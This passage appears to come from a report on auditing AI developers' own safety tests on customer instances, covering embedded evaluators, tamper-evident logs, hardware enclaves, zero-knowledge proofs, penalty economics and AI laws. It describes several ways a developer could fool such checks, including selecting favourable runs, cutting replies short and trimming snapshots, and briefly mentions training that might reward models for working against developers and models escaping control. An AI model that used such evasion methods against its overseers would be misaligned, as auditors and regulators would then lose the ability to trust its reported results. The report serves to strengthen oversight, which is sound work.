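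Apollo's part is the closest to a claim-by-claim audit. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for redactions because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

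Under the same terms, an auditor who heard from an engineer that the list omitted free accounts could not publish this on the engineer's word, but could then establish it by counting the free accounts in the storage system. Learning where to look is probably the main benefit of access to staff, so restrictions on that access are harmful. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the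 choice of assessors but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

### Access, evidence and dependence

One objection is in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents can't get anything done, just like an auditor given none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Apollo's method partly answers this, since an evaluator can use a specific claim to identify which documents matter. Two people with the right database access could test the claim "The list contains all 200,000 instances" in a few days, but "Nobody treated the test differently" would take much longer to test and might never be settled.

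The other objection is that evaluators depend on the companies they assess. No law requires outside evaluations, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, so companies choose their evaluators and decide how long they get. SecureBio had agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and got four. Under a voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, at least 20 are often necessary. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it receives access and free computing from them and has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

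Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies already run a joint business group. The signatories of the open letter wanted to exclude evaluators with significant business ties of this kind.

Control over publication was still under negotiation in October. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential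 information, not to approve full texts. The companies understandably worry that an evaluator might carry secrets to a rival. One measure under discussion was to have employees observe evaluators at work, which would make it difficult for an engineer to tell them anything in confidence.

Evaluators may also become too friendly with the staff. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's article. Rotating evaluators out after a few months would help, but each replacement would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

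The exception for customers' data is a more basic limit for adapted instances. Even the open letter's signatories, who wanted very broad access, would let companies keep customers' sensitive data from evaluators. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use. An embedded auditor would therefore probably not open the 300 snapshots, but could check almost everything around them, including the list, the filters, the server settings and the record of runs. That would bring the test closer to the second of the four AI Assurance Levels. Sending six people for four months would be far too expensive for a quarterly test, but evaluators already working at the developer for other reasons could witness 30 re-runs at little extra cost.

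## Technical proof that the reported test was run

Neither witnesses nor auditors working inside the developer can watch the servers throughout every run, so the auditor also needs evidence about the run. This can be logs that show whether they were later changed, reports signed by the hardware, or mathematical proofs that a computation gave a stated answer.

### Logs that reveal later changes

In a hash-chained log, every line contains the hash of the line before it. If someone changes line 5,000, its hash changes and line 5,001 no longer matches, so the forger has to rewrite every later line. An outsider who already holds one of the later hashes can detect the rewrite.

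In the invented example, the log would start with the hashes of the test specification and the list of instances. Each instance's lines would begin with the hash of its snapshot, and the last line would hold the totals, which the developer signs. Every ten minutes during the 48-hour run, the harness would send the latest hash to the auditor or to a time-stamping service, which signs it together with the time. The harness would send 288 hashes in total, or about 9 kilobytes. The overhead is close to zero for a model of any size.

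A developer that tested 320 instances could no longer delete 2,000 log lines and renumber the rest undetected, because the auditor would hold hashes from before the deletion. However, the chain protects only what the developer logged. An engineer could run all 300 snapshots on the first day without logging anything, change the awkward results, and log the edited version on the second day, and the auditor would notice only that the log started late.

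Closing this gap requires the program that runs the test to write the record where the operator cannot tamper with it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. Each application would get a signed, time-stamped record that links hashes of the submission, the model and the scoring rubric to the resulting score. The paper reports no measurements, and its design relies on special hardware for the signing.

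### Reports that the hardware signs

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an area of memory that the chip encrypts so that even the operating system cannot read or change it. The chip hashes the software it loads into the enclave and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate. If the auditor supplies a fresh random number for the chip to sign along with the hash, the developer can't reuse an old signature.

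Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that runs safety tests this way. Applied to the invented example, the procedure would be:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on the harness and the software that runs the model, and publish their hashes.
2. The enclave starts, and the chip signs a report of what it loaded.
3. The developer sends in the model's weights and a snapshot, and the auditor sends in the 100 tasks. Both encrypt their files so that only the enclave can open them.
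4. The enclave hashes everything it received, runs the test and scores the answers.
5. The chip signs the total together with the hashes of the weights, the snapshots and the tasks.

The auditor then compares the 300 snapshot hashes with the committed list. A filter inside the enclave would change the software's hash, and a filter outside could not read the encrypted tasks. The developer would also never see the questions, which solves a problem that late release only reduces.

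The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining increase came from not using a GPU. The prototype ran at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it in memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. This 7.5-point drop is half the 15-point safety margin in the invented example, and it would make every instance look safer.

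GPUs with enclaves would avoid much of this overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected it to fall to as little as fivefold, but noted that an enclave could not yet span the several GPUs that the largest models need. Bicakci reports that Microsoft already offers a language model service in an enclave, with a publicly checkable policy on what the enclave may load. Song (2026) writes in *FlashProve-Next* that enclaves tie a test to particular chips and do not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

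The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and trust that the chip can resist attacks by whoever owns the machine, which here may be the developer. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves. They suggest running the test on chips from different manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break each one. But customers' notes could leak from every extra type of chip.

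### Proving the arithmetic

With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor relies on mathematics instead of trusting the chip. The proof shows that a computation gave a stated result without revealing the private data that went into it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main parts of such a proof. A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and every entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets the auditor check such a sum without adding it up.

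In a small example, h(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy, and the developer claims that the four values of h with x and y each equal to 0 or 1 add up to 11.

1. The developer sends the formula h(z, 0) + h(z, 1) = 2 + 7z. The auditor puts in z = 0 and z = 1 and gets 2 + 9 = 11, as claimed.
2. The auditor picks a random number, say 5. The formula gives 37, so the developer must now show that h(5, 0) + h(5, 1) = 37.
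3. The developer sends h(5, z) = 11 + 15z. The auditor checks that 11 + 26 = 37 and picks another random number, say 4, which gives 71.
4. The auditor calculates h(5, 4) = 1 + 10 + 60 = 71, and the claim holds.

If the developer had claimed 12, it would have needed a false formula in step 1, such as 2 + 8z. At z = 5 that formula gives 42 instead of 37, so the developer would have to defend another false sum, and the last step would expose it. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the developer escapes detection only if the auditor happens to pick the crossing point in one of the rounds. If the auditor picks from two billion numbers, the chance of that is one in two billion per round, and a sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds.

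In a real proof the auditor can't calculate step 4, because the weights are secret. Instead, the developer commits to the weights beforehand and later reveals a single value that the auditor can check against the commitment. Random masking hides anything else the exchange might disclose. For steps that are not sums, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table of correct pairs.

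The developer would commit to the weights and the snapshots, run each task, and prove that the committed weights turned each prompt into its answer. The auditor's program would check the proofs and score the answers. The proofs must also show that each prompt was built using the committed snapshot. Otherwise the developer could leave out the customer's notes, prove that it ran the base model correctly, and report about 40%.

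### What the newest proofs cost

| System | Largest model | Reported cost | Hides private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens, against 0.095 seconds to run the model | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, with proofs taking 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | No |
| Attestable's prover | Gemma 4 31B, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second | Yes, according to the company |
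| Anthropic's FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second, or 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the text | Yes |

The GPT-2 figures come from *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026), which splits the proof into parts that run in parallel, making it up to 6.84 times faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the Qwen system and describes FlashProve, but the FlashProve slowdown figure comes from Song. Xia and colleagues list the Attestable result and note that it comes from the company's own blog. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable labelled its August 2026 figures as alpha results and limited the text to 16,000 tokens. The four systems ran on different hardware, so the table gives only a rough ranking.

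The invented test allows up to 12 billion tokens over its two runs. At Solberg's speed for 4,096 tokens, proving them all within 48 hours would take nearly 1,600 GPUs. That estimate is optimistic, because one task may use 200,000 tokens and Solberg's longest proof covers 16,384. Instead, the auditor could wait until the developer has committed to all its answers, then ask for proofs of a few short ones.

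*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to proving a test score. According to Xia and colleagues, it certifies that a committed model reaches a claimed value of its training objective on inputs that an auditor chose. For a 512-token input, proving time rose from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof covers only some of the model's operations, and it certifies the training objective rather than the number of tasks solved.

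### Proofs designed to catch a different cheat

Most of this research aims to catch providers that secretly serve a cheaper model to save money. A developer trying to cheat an audit would instead run the right model in full but make it give wrong answers.

Song's system proves a random selection of the steps in an ordinary run. With its default settings, it can accept a reply in which just under half the tokens break the sampling rule, which governs how each next token is chosen. In the invented test, the answer that the program checks might be five tokens at the end of a 5,000-token reply. The developer could change those five and still produce a valid proof. Lowering the limit to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much proving work and still miss a change of five tokens, or 0.1%. Song says the system's guarantee does not cover such small changes.

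Solberg reports that FlashProve by default checks one token per proof, and that a reply someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. An engineer could therefore make an instance fail a task by stopping it just before it gave its answer. Sable covers every token, the rule for stopping, and the random seed that determines which words the model picks. The auditor has to set the seed, because a developer who chose it could rerun an instance that solves a task half the time with new seeds until it failed.

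Sable's proofs reveal some of the values inside the computation, which makes Sable less suitable for an audit. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, fewer than the 30,000 tasks in one full run of the invented test. The proofs could also expose customers' notes. Adding zero knowledge to Sable, which would hide these values, is still future work.

### Recomputing an answer when runs differ

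Recomputing an answer is a way to check it without an elaborate proof, but the same model can give different answers to the same question even with the same random seed. Computers round the results of most AI calculations, and the rounding depends on the software and on which other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two equally likely words the model picks, and this changes the rest of the answer.

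A checker can keep an early difference from spreading by feeding the recorded answer back into the model and checking each step from there. In TOPLOC, as Solberg describes it, the provider stores hashes of some of the model's internal values, and someone who has the model recomputes them and looks for an approximate match. Song uses a similar principle, with a separate rounding tolerance for each operation. In tests on five models, honest runs stayed within tolerance in all 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations and 1.96 million other checks. When Song switched the matrix calculations to lower precision, about 68% of the total computation fell outside tolerance. The check would therefore detect a developer that quietly served customers' clones at lower precision.

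According to Song, these methods work when the checker has the weights, the readable text and the seed. The auditor in the invented example has neither the weights nor the readable text, so the recomputation would have to happen in an enclave or in front of witnesses at the developer's offices.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an option that takes less computation. The developer commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals a small part for checking. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zero-knowledge proof took 388.3 seconds. But a single check can miss an altered step, and each check reveals some of the weights.

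Rounding differences disappear if the model uses only whole numbers, as Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B does. Two runs with the same seed then match exactly, so any difference means something changed. In batches of 32 requests, Solberg's version generated text at 79% of the speed of a common compressed version. Its most likely next word differed from the original model's 13.7% of the time, and it scored 1.4 points lower on a general-knowledge test. A developer that used a whole-number version only for the audit would be testing a slightly different model from the one customers have. The base-model controls would show how much the scores had shifted.

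### How close signed results are to use

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI systems in use. Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's Evals platform and Google's Vertex AI all ran evaluations for customers but returned the results unsigned. OpenAI planned to shut its platform on 30 November. Ansari rates unsigned reports as deployable now and cryptographically signed results as requiring research, which means they are roughly five to ten years away. Running a model in an enclave is "near-term," or two to three years away, and he attributes the wait to vendors' product decisions, since the hardware already exists.

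The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second rater gave the same score on five of the seven they both rated. The evidence on vendors dates from May 2026, and the research has advanced since. Ansari wrote that zero-knowledge proofs had been demonstrated for small models. By November, Anthropic's system had covered a model with 400.7 billion parameters. The October and November papers still concern proofs of single answers or of a training objective, and they describe no service that signs the result of a whole evaluation.

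For a first audit, the hash-chained log is the obvious choice because it costs almost nothing and needs no new hardware. Tests could next run in a GPU enclave, starting with the 20 base-model controls and planted accounts, whose files belong to no real customer. For now, zero-knowledge proofs are probably worth their cost only for a few disputed answers.

### What a valid proof would leave open

Even if the developer could prove that the 300 listed snapshots gave the reported scores, with none above 55%, several of the auditor's doubts would remain.

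A proof, like a hash, covers only the instances on the list, so any exceedances the developer left off would still be hidden.

The test could also measure the wrong thing. A proof that the test was run is just as valid if some of the tasks are faulty or the scoring rule does not match the safety case. As Bicakci puts it, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." Scher and Thiergart (2024), discussing tests between rival countries in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly warn that even if the security problems were solved, the science of evaluation might be too young to establish many important properties of AI systems.

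The snapshots might not match what customers use. If a copying program dropped the oldest notes from large memories, the hashes would still match the shortened copies. A customer that can export its stored notes could compare them with the snapshot if the developer provided the snapshot and a way to check its hash.

Scher and Thiergart suggest confirming that the code and weights in the test are the same as those in deployment. Schnabl and colleagues designed a way to do this. Customers also use the model inside an enclave, and each reply comes with a signed report that ties the reply to the audited model. If an instance of the assistant has memory, its weights and software would keep matching the report until the next update, but its notes would differ from the snapshot as soon as it saved a new note.

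## Penalties for false or missing results

Any check can miss a false result. A developer that would gain by misreporting can therefore weigh that gain against the chance of being caught and what it would then lose.

### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who make this comparison in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). If *G* is the gain from misreporting, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty, misreporting does not pay when:

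*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose an honest report in the invented example would cause a product delay costing $50 million. Misreporting avoids that cost, so *G* is $50 million and the penalty must exceed $50 million divided by *p*. The table applies this to some of the earlier checks, assuming that a re-run always exposes an altered score and that the planted instances look like real customers' accounts.

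| What the developer hides | Check | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 exceedance | 30 random re-runs | 10% | $500 million |
| 1 exceedance | 150 random re-runs | 50% | $100 million |
| 15 exceedances | 30 random re-runs | 80% | $62.5 million |
| 1 exceedance | Ten planted instances | 91% | $55 million |
| 1 exceedance | 285 random re-runs | 95% | $53 million |

More checking is a cheap substitute for a larger penalty. Increasing the number of re-runs from 30 to 285 would add about $51,000 in computing costs, plus the witnesses' time, and cut the required penalty by almost $450 million.

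If a regulator could prove its case only half the time, an 80% chance of detection would mean only a 40% chance of a penalty, and the required penalty would double to $125 million. A developer caught early, however, might have to delay the product and so lose its gain, *G*, as well as paying the penalty. The penalty would then only have to exceed *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the chance of detection. That is $450 million when *p* is 10% and $12.5 million when it is 80%.

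Becker's condition assumes that whoever misreports makes this calculation. An engineer who drops an awkward result the night before a deadline may never think about the company's fines, but may well think about someone from the auditor re-running the test in the morning. This is another reason to spend on detection first.

### When the developer reports nothing

A developer whose test results exceed a limit could avoid reporting them by missing the deadline or withdrawing from the audit. If missing results carry no penalty, withholding them is better for the developer than reporting them honestly or falsifying them.

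A missing report is always detected, so the penalty only has to match what the developer would lose by honestly reporting a bad result. The simplest way to arrange this is for the safety case to treat a missing report as a failed test, which holds up the product until the developer delivers the report. The sampling rules already count a snapshot that the developer failed to copy as an exceedance, and this rule does the same for the whole audit.

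### What existing laws would reach

None of the laws below mentions tests that developers run on customers' instances. The answers in the last two columns are therefore interpretations of the laws' general wording, and no court has ruled on them in such a case.

| Law | Maximum penalty | False total in a voluntary test | Missing total |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Probably, if the test concerns catastrophic risk | Only if the developer's published framework promises the test |
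| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in California | As in California |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Under SB 813, an auditor can lose its official status | No, because they regulate auditors | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only if the European Commission asks for it or a required document relies on it | Only if the Commission asks for it |
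| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | Usually no fine for a first offence | Only if it is likely to mislead customers | Rarely |

### The three state laws on false statements

California acted first, and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) bans any "materially false or misleading statement" by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

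The ban also applies to unpublished statements, so it should cover a report form sent to an auditor. It would probably apply to a false total on a test of biological weapons knowledge. A test of ordinary hacking skill is less clear, because the definition concerns attacks that the model carries out largely by itself. A developer could also argue that "0 of 300 exceeded 55%" describes test scores, not risk, but that argument would be weak if the developer's safety case relied on the total.

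A mistaken statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who compared the list with billing records before signing could probably rely on this exemption, while one who signed without asking anybody would have more trouble. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the penalty, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

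SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework, the document it must publish on how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer that wrote the quarterly test into its framework would therefore break the law by skipping the test. But nothing requires it to include the test, and it can amend the framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

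New York's RAISE Act, as amended by a bill on the New York State Senate's website, has the same ban and the same exemption, and rules out private lawsuits. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, although the law firm describes fines "starting at $1 million". The firm also warns that the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge, since a presidential order directs agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

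Illinois copied most of this in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike the other two laws, it also requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, of whether a large developer has complied with its framework and the related duties. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary, and its pay can't depend on the findings. A developer that fails to hire an auditor faces the same penalties as one that makes a false statement. The audit covers compliance, not capability, so it would include a test on customers' instances only if the developer's framework promised one.

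With a maximum penalty of $1 million, even certain detection would not outweigh the $50 million gain in the invented example. A court might count each false clause or altered score as a separate violation, but reaching $62.5 million would take 63 violations. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. New York's first version allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Those earlier maximums would also have been smaller than the $50 million gain.

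An audit contract could copy a small Illinois provision. A developer that gives false information in its registration statement, which covers matters such as its owners and contacts, owes $1,000 for each day it fails to correct the information. Because the total grows with each day of delay, the developer has more reason to correct an error soon than it would under a fixed penalty.

### California's laws on auditors

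On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two more bills. SB 813 requires the state to set up a system for recognising "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

Under SB 813, an auditor can lose its recognition for material misrepresentations in its audit reports. The law does not penalise a developer for giving the auditor a false total, and it does not require any developer to have an audit. An auditor that repeats a developer's false total as fact could therefore lose its recognition while the developer faces no penalty under SB 813. This is a good reason for an auditor to publish only the procedures it carried out and their results.

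SB 813 could also make misreporting slightly more attractive. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer could therefore use a clean audit based on false totals in its defence.

### European and federal law

Article 101 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows much larger fines. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. If the invented developer had a worldwide turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million. At that maximum, the expected fine would exceed a $50 million gain if the chance of detection were above one in six.

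A total sent to a private auditor is not an answer to the Commission, but the Commission could request the completed report form, and a developer that then handed over a false total would risk the fine. If the developer sells in Europe, the auditor could write into the specification that the Commission may see the form. The Commission can also evaluate models itself and fine a provider that refuses access.

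In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, meaning claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The ban would cover an advertisement saying "independently tested, no exceedances", but probably not a private report to an auditor. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop. Fines, of more than $50,000 per breach, follow only if the company later breaches that order.

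State consumer law may be a bigger threat. California's unfair competition law lets public prosecutors seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 200,000 customers as a violation, the maximum would be $500 million, which equals the break-even penalty at a 10% chance of detection. Courts rarely impose the maximum, and the developer would dispute whether customers outside California count.

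The penalty for a false result also depends on who the auditor is. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency in an official matter is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so the same false total would carry a much heavier risk if a government institute had commissioned the test.

### The Hyundai and Kia settlement

US regulators have penalised manufacturers for false figures from their own tests. In November 2014, Hyundai and Kia settled a case over the fuel economy and greenhouse gas emissions of about 1.2 million cars from the 2012 and 2013 model years. The companies had overstated fuel economy by one to six miles per gallon, depending on the model.

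The error came from a step before the laboratory test. Carmakers let a car coast on a track to measure how much air and tyres slow it, then set the laboratory's rollers to match. According to the EPA, Hyundai and Kia chose favourable results instead of averaging a large number of runs, and in some cases relied mainly on runs with a tailwind. The companies blamed errors in their procedures and did not admit breaking the law.

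Drivers complained that their cars fell short of the advertised mileage. The EPA then tested a 2012 Hyundai Elantra, got results that differed from the company's, and widened its investigation to other models. If a regulator had repeated only the laboratory stage, using the company's figure for resistance, it would have reproduced the error. An auditor who re-runs a test on the developer's snapshots has the same problem if the copying program left out part of each memory.

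| Consequence | Amount |
|---|---|
| Civil penalty | $100 million |
| Loss of greenhouse gas credits | Over $200 million, by the government's estimate |
| Measures to prevent a repeat, including a separate group to oversee testing | About $50 million |
| Compensation for owners, under a separate settlement announced in 2013 | Up to $395 million |

The total is up to $745 million, more than seven times the civil penalty. Most of that amount depended on laws that have no equivalent for AI. At that time, the Clean Air Act allowed penalties of up to $37,500 per car, so the maximum penalty grew with the number of cars sold.

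The same selection of favourable runs would be very effective in the invented example. An instance with a true score of 58% has about a 31% chance of scoring 55% or lower on the 100-item test. If the developer ran it five times and reported only the lowest score, the chance would be about 84%. The reported score would still come from a real run, so the signed statement has to cover every run the developer started.

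### Penalties in the contract

An auditor can't rely on a $500 million contract penalty, because American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum far out of proportion to the likely loss, and a false total costs the auditor itself very little.

Customers have more to lose, so the developer could promise in its customer contracts that its statement to the auditor is true and offer a credit on the bill if it proves false. Cloud companies already give such credits when their services fail. At $313 per customer, the credits would cost about $62.6 million across 200,000 instances, just above the penalty needed if the chance of detection is 80%.

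The auditor can also withdraw its certificate, the published finding that the developer's claim held. The harm to the developer depends on who requires a certificate. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules, particularly for systems in areas such as health and defence. If losing the certificate for a year cost the developer $100 million in profit, a 50% chance of detection would be about enough to deter it. Withdrawal would do the developer little harm if no buyer required a certificate.

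Publishing a developer's refusal to return results needs no court and costs almost nothing, but the contract has to give the auditor that right before the test starts. The contract should also specify the wording, for example "The developer did not return results by the agreed date," so that the two sides do not spend months negotiating it.

Another useful term would automatically require witnessed runs if a re-run shows a gap that the developer can't explain. In each of the next two audits, the auditor's staff would watch re-runs of all 300 instances. The computing would cost perhaps $60,000 per audit, which the developer would hardly notice. Hiding an exceedance in those audits would almost certainly fail, so a penalty of little more than $50 million would deter it. The requirement should not depend on proof of cheating, which could take years.

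### Protecting employees who speak up

An employee who saw the result change could raise the chance of detection more than many re-runs would. Suppose five people worked on the test and each had a 10% chance of reporting a false total. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one reported it would be 41%. Adding this to 30 random re-runs would raise the chance of detection from 10% to 47% and lower the required penalty from $500 million to about $107 million. These figures are optimistic, because colleagues influence each other and a developer who cheated carefully would involve fewer people.

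SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The developer may not punish them for disclosing a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

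SB 53's whistleblower protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to act. Outside auditors are not on the list in AGORA's text, so an engineer who told the auditor that 50,000 accounts were missing would have to rely on other laws or on a promise from the developer. The audit contract should release staff from their confidentiality agreements when they talk to the auditor about the test, and forbid retaliation. It should name contractors, because a developer might hire them to run the test and the California amendments removed them from SB 53's protections.

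Illinois gives the same group of employees similar protections. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Some American regulators also pay for information. In 2021 the road-safety agency awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that Hyundai and Kia were too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. None of the three state AI laws offers a reward. Even if one paid 30%, the reward from a $1 million penalty would be $300,000, which may not be enough to persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career.

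### Why heavy penalties may drive developers away

Developers take part in these tests voluntarily, so they can avoid every contractual penalty by staying out, and honest developers would have reason to. Suppose an honest developer has a 5% chance of making a mistake that makes its total wrong, and the auditor has an 80% chance of finding it. If the penalty for a mistake is $500 million, the same as for fraud, the expected cost is $20 million per audit. For a quarterly test, that is $80 million a year, which is more than the cost of the delayed product.

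Developers that still took part might report their results more vaguely. A developer's lawyers would prefer "we are not aware of any material exceedance" to "0 of 300", because the first statement is much harder to prove false. The auditor can insist on the exact wording only if the developer still wants the certificate. A regulator could argue that vague wording is misleading, which the state laws also forbid, but that case would be hard to win.

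Penalizing corrected mistakes less than hidden ones would remove most of the burden on honest developers. The EPA's audit policy does this for environmental violations. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly can avoid the punitive part of the fine, but the EPA can still recover whatever the company gained from the violation. The company has to come forward before a regulator or another outsider would have found the problem, and repeat offenders do not qualify.

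The contract for a developer-run test could allow corrections without penalty for a few days after the developer commits to its results. This period must end before the auditor announces which instances it will re-run. Otherwise, the developer could alter many scores, wait for the announcement, and correct only those among the 30 selected instances.

Some developers will discover months later that they missed an exceedance, and will face the original choice again. Reporting it would cost $50 million in delay plus any reduced penalty. With a 10% chance of detection and a $500 million penalty, staying silent also has an expected cost of $50 million, so even a small penalty for reporting would make silence cheaper. The contract should therefore waive the penalty for errors that the developer reports itself. If the chance of detection were 91%, silence would cost $455 million on average, and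 the auditor could charge for late corrections without discouraging them.

Altered logs and trimmed snapshots should not be forgiven, because they are unlikely to be accidents. A developer that plans to be honest gives up very little by accepting a heavy penalty for them, so refusing one would be some evidence that the developer does not plan to be honest.
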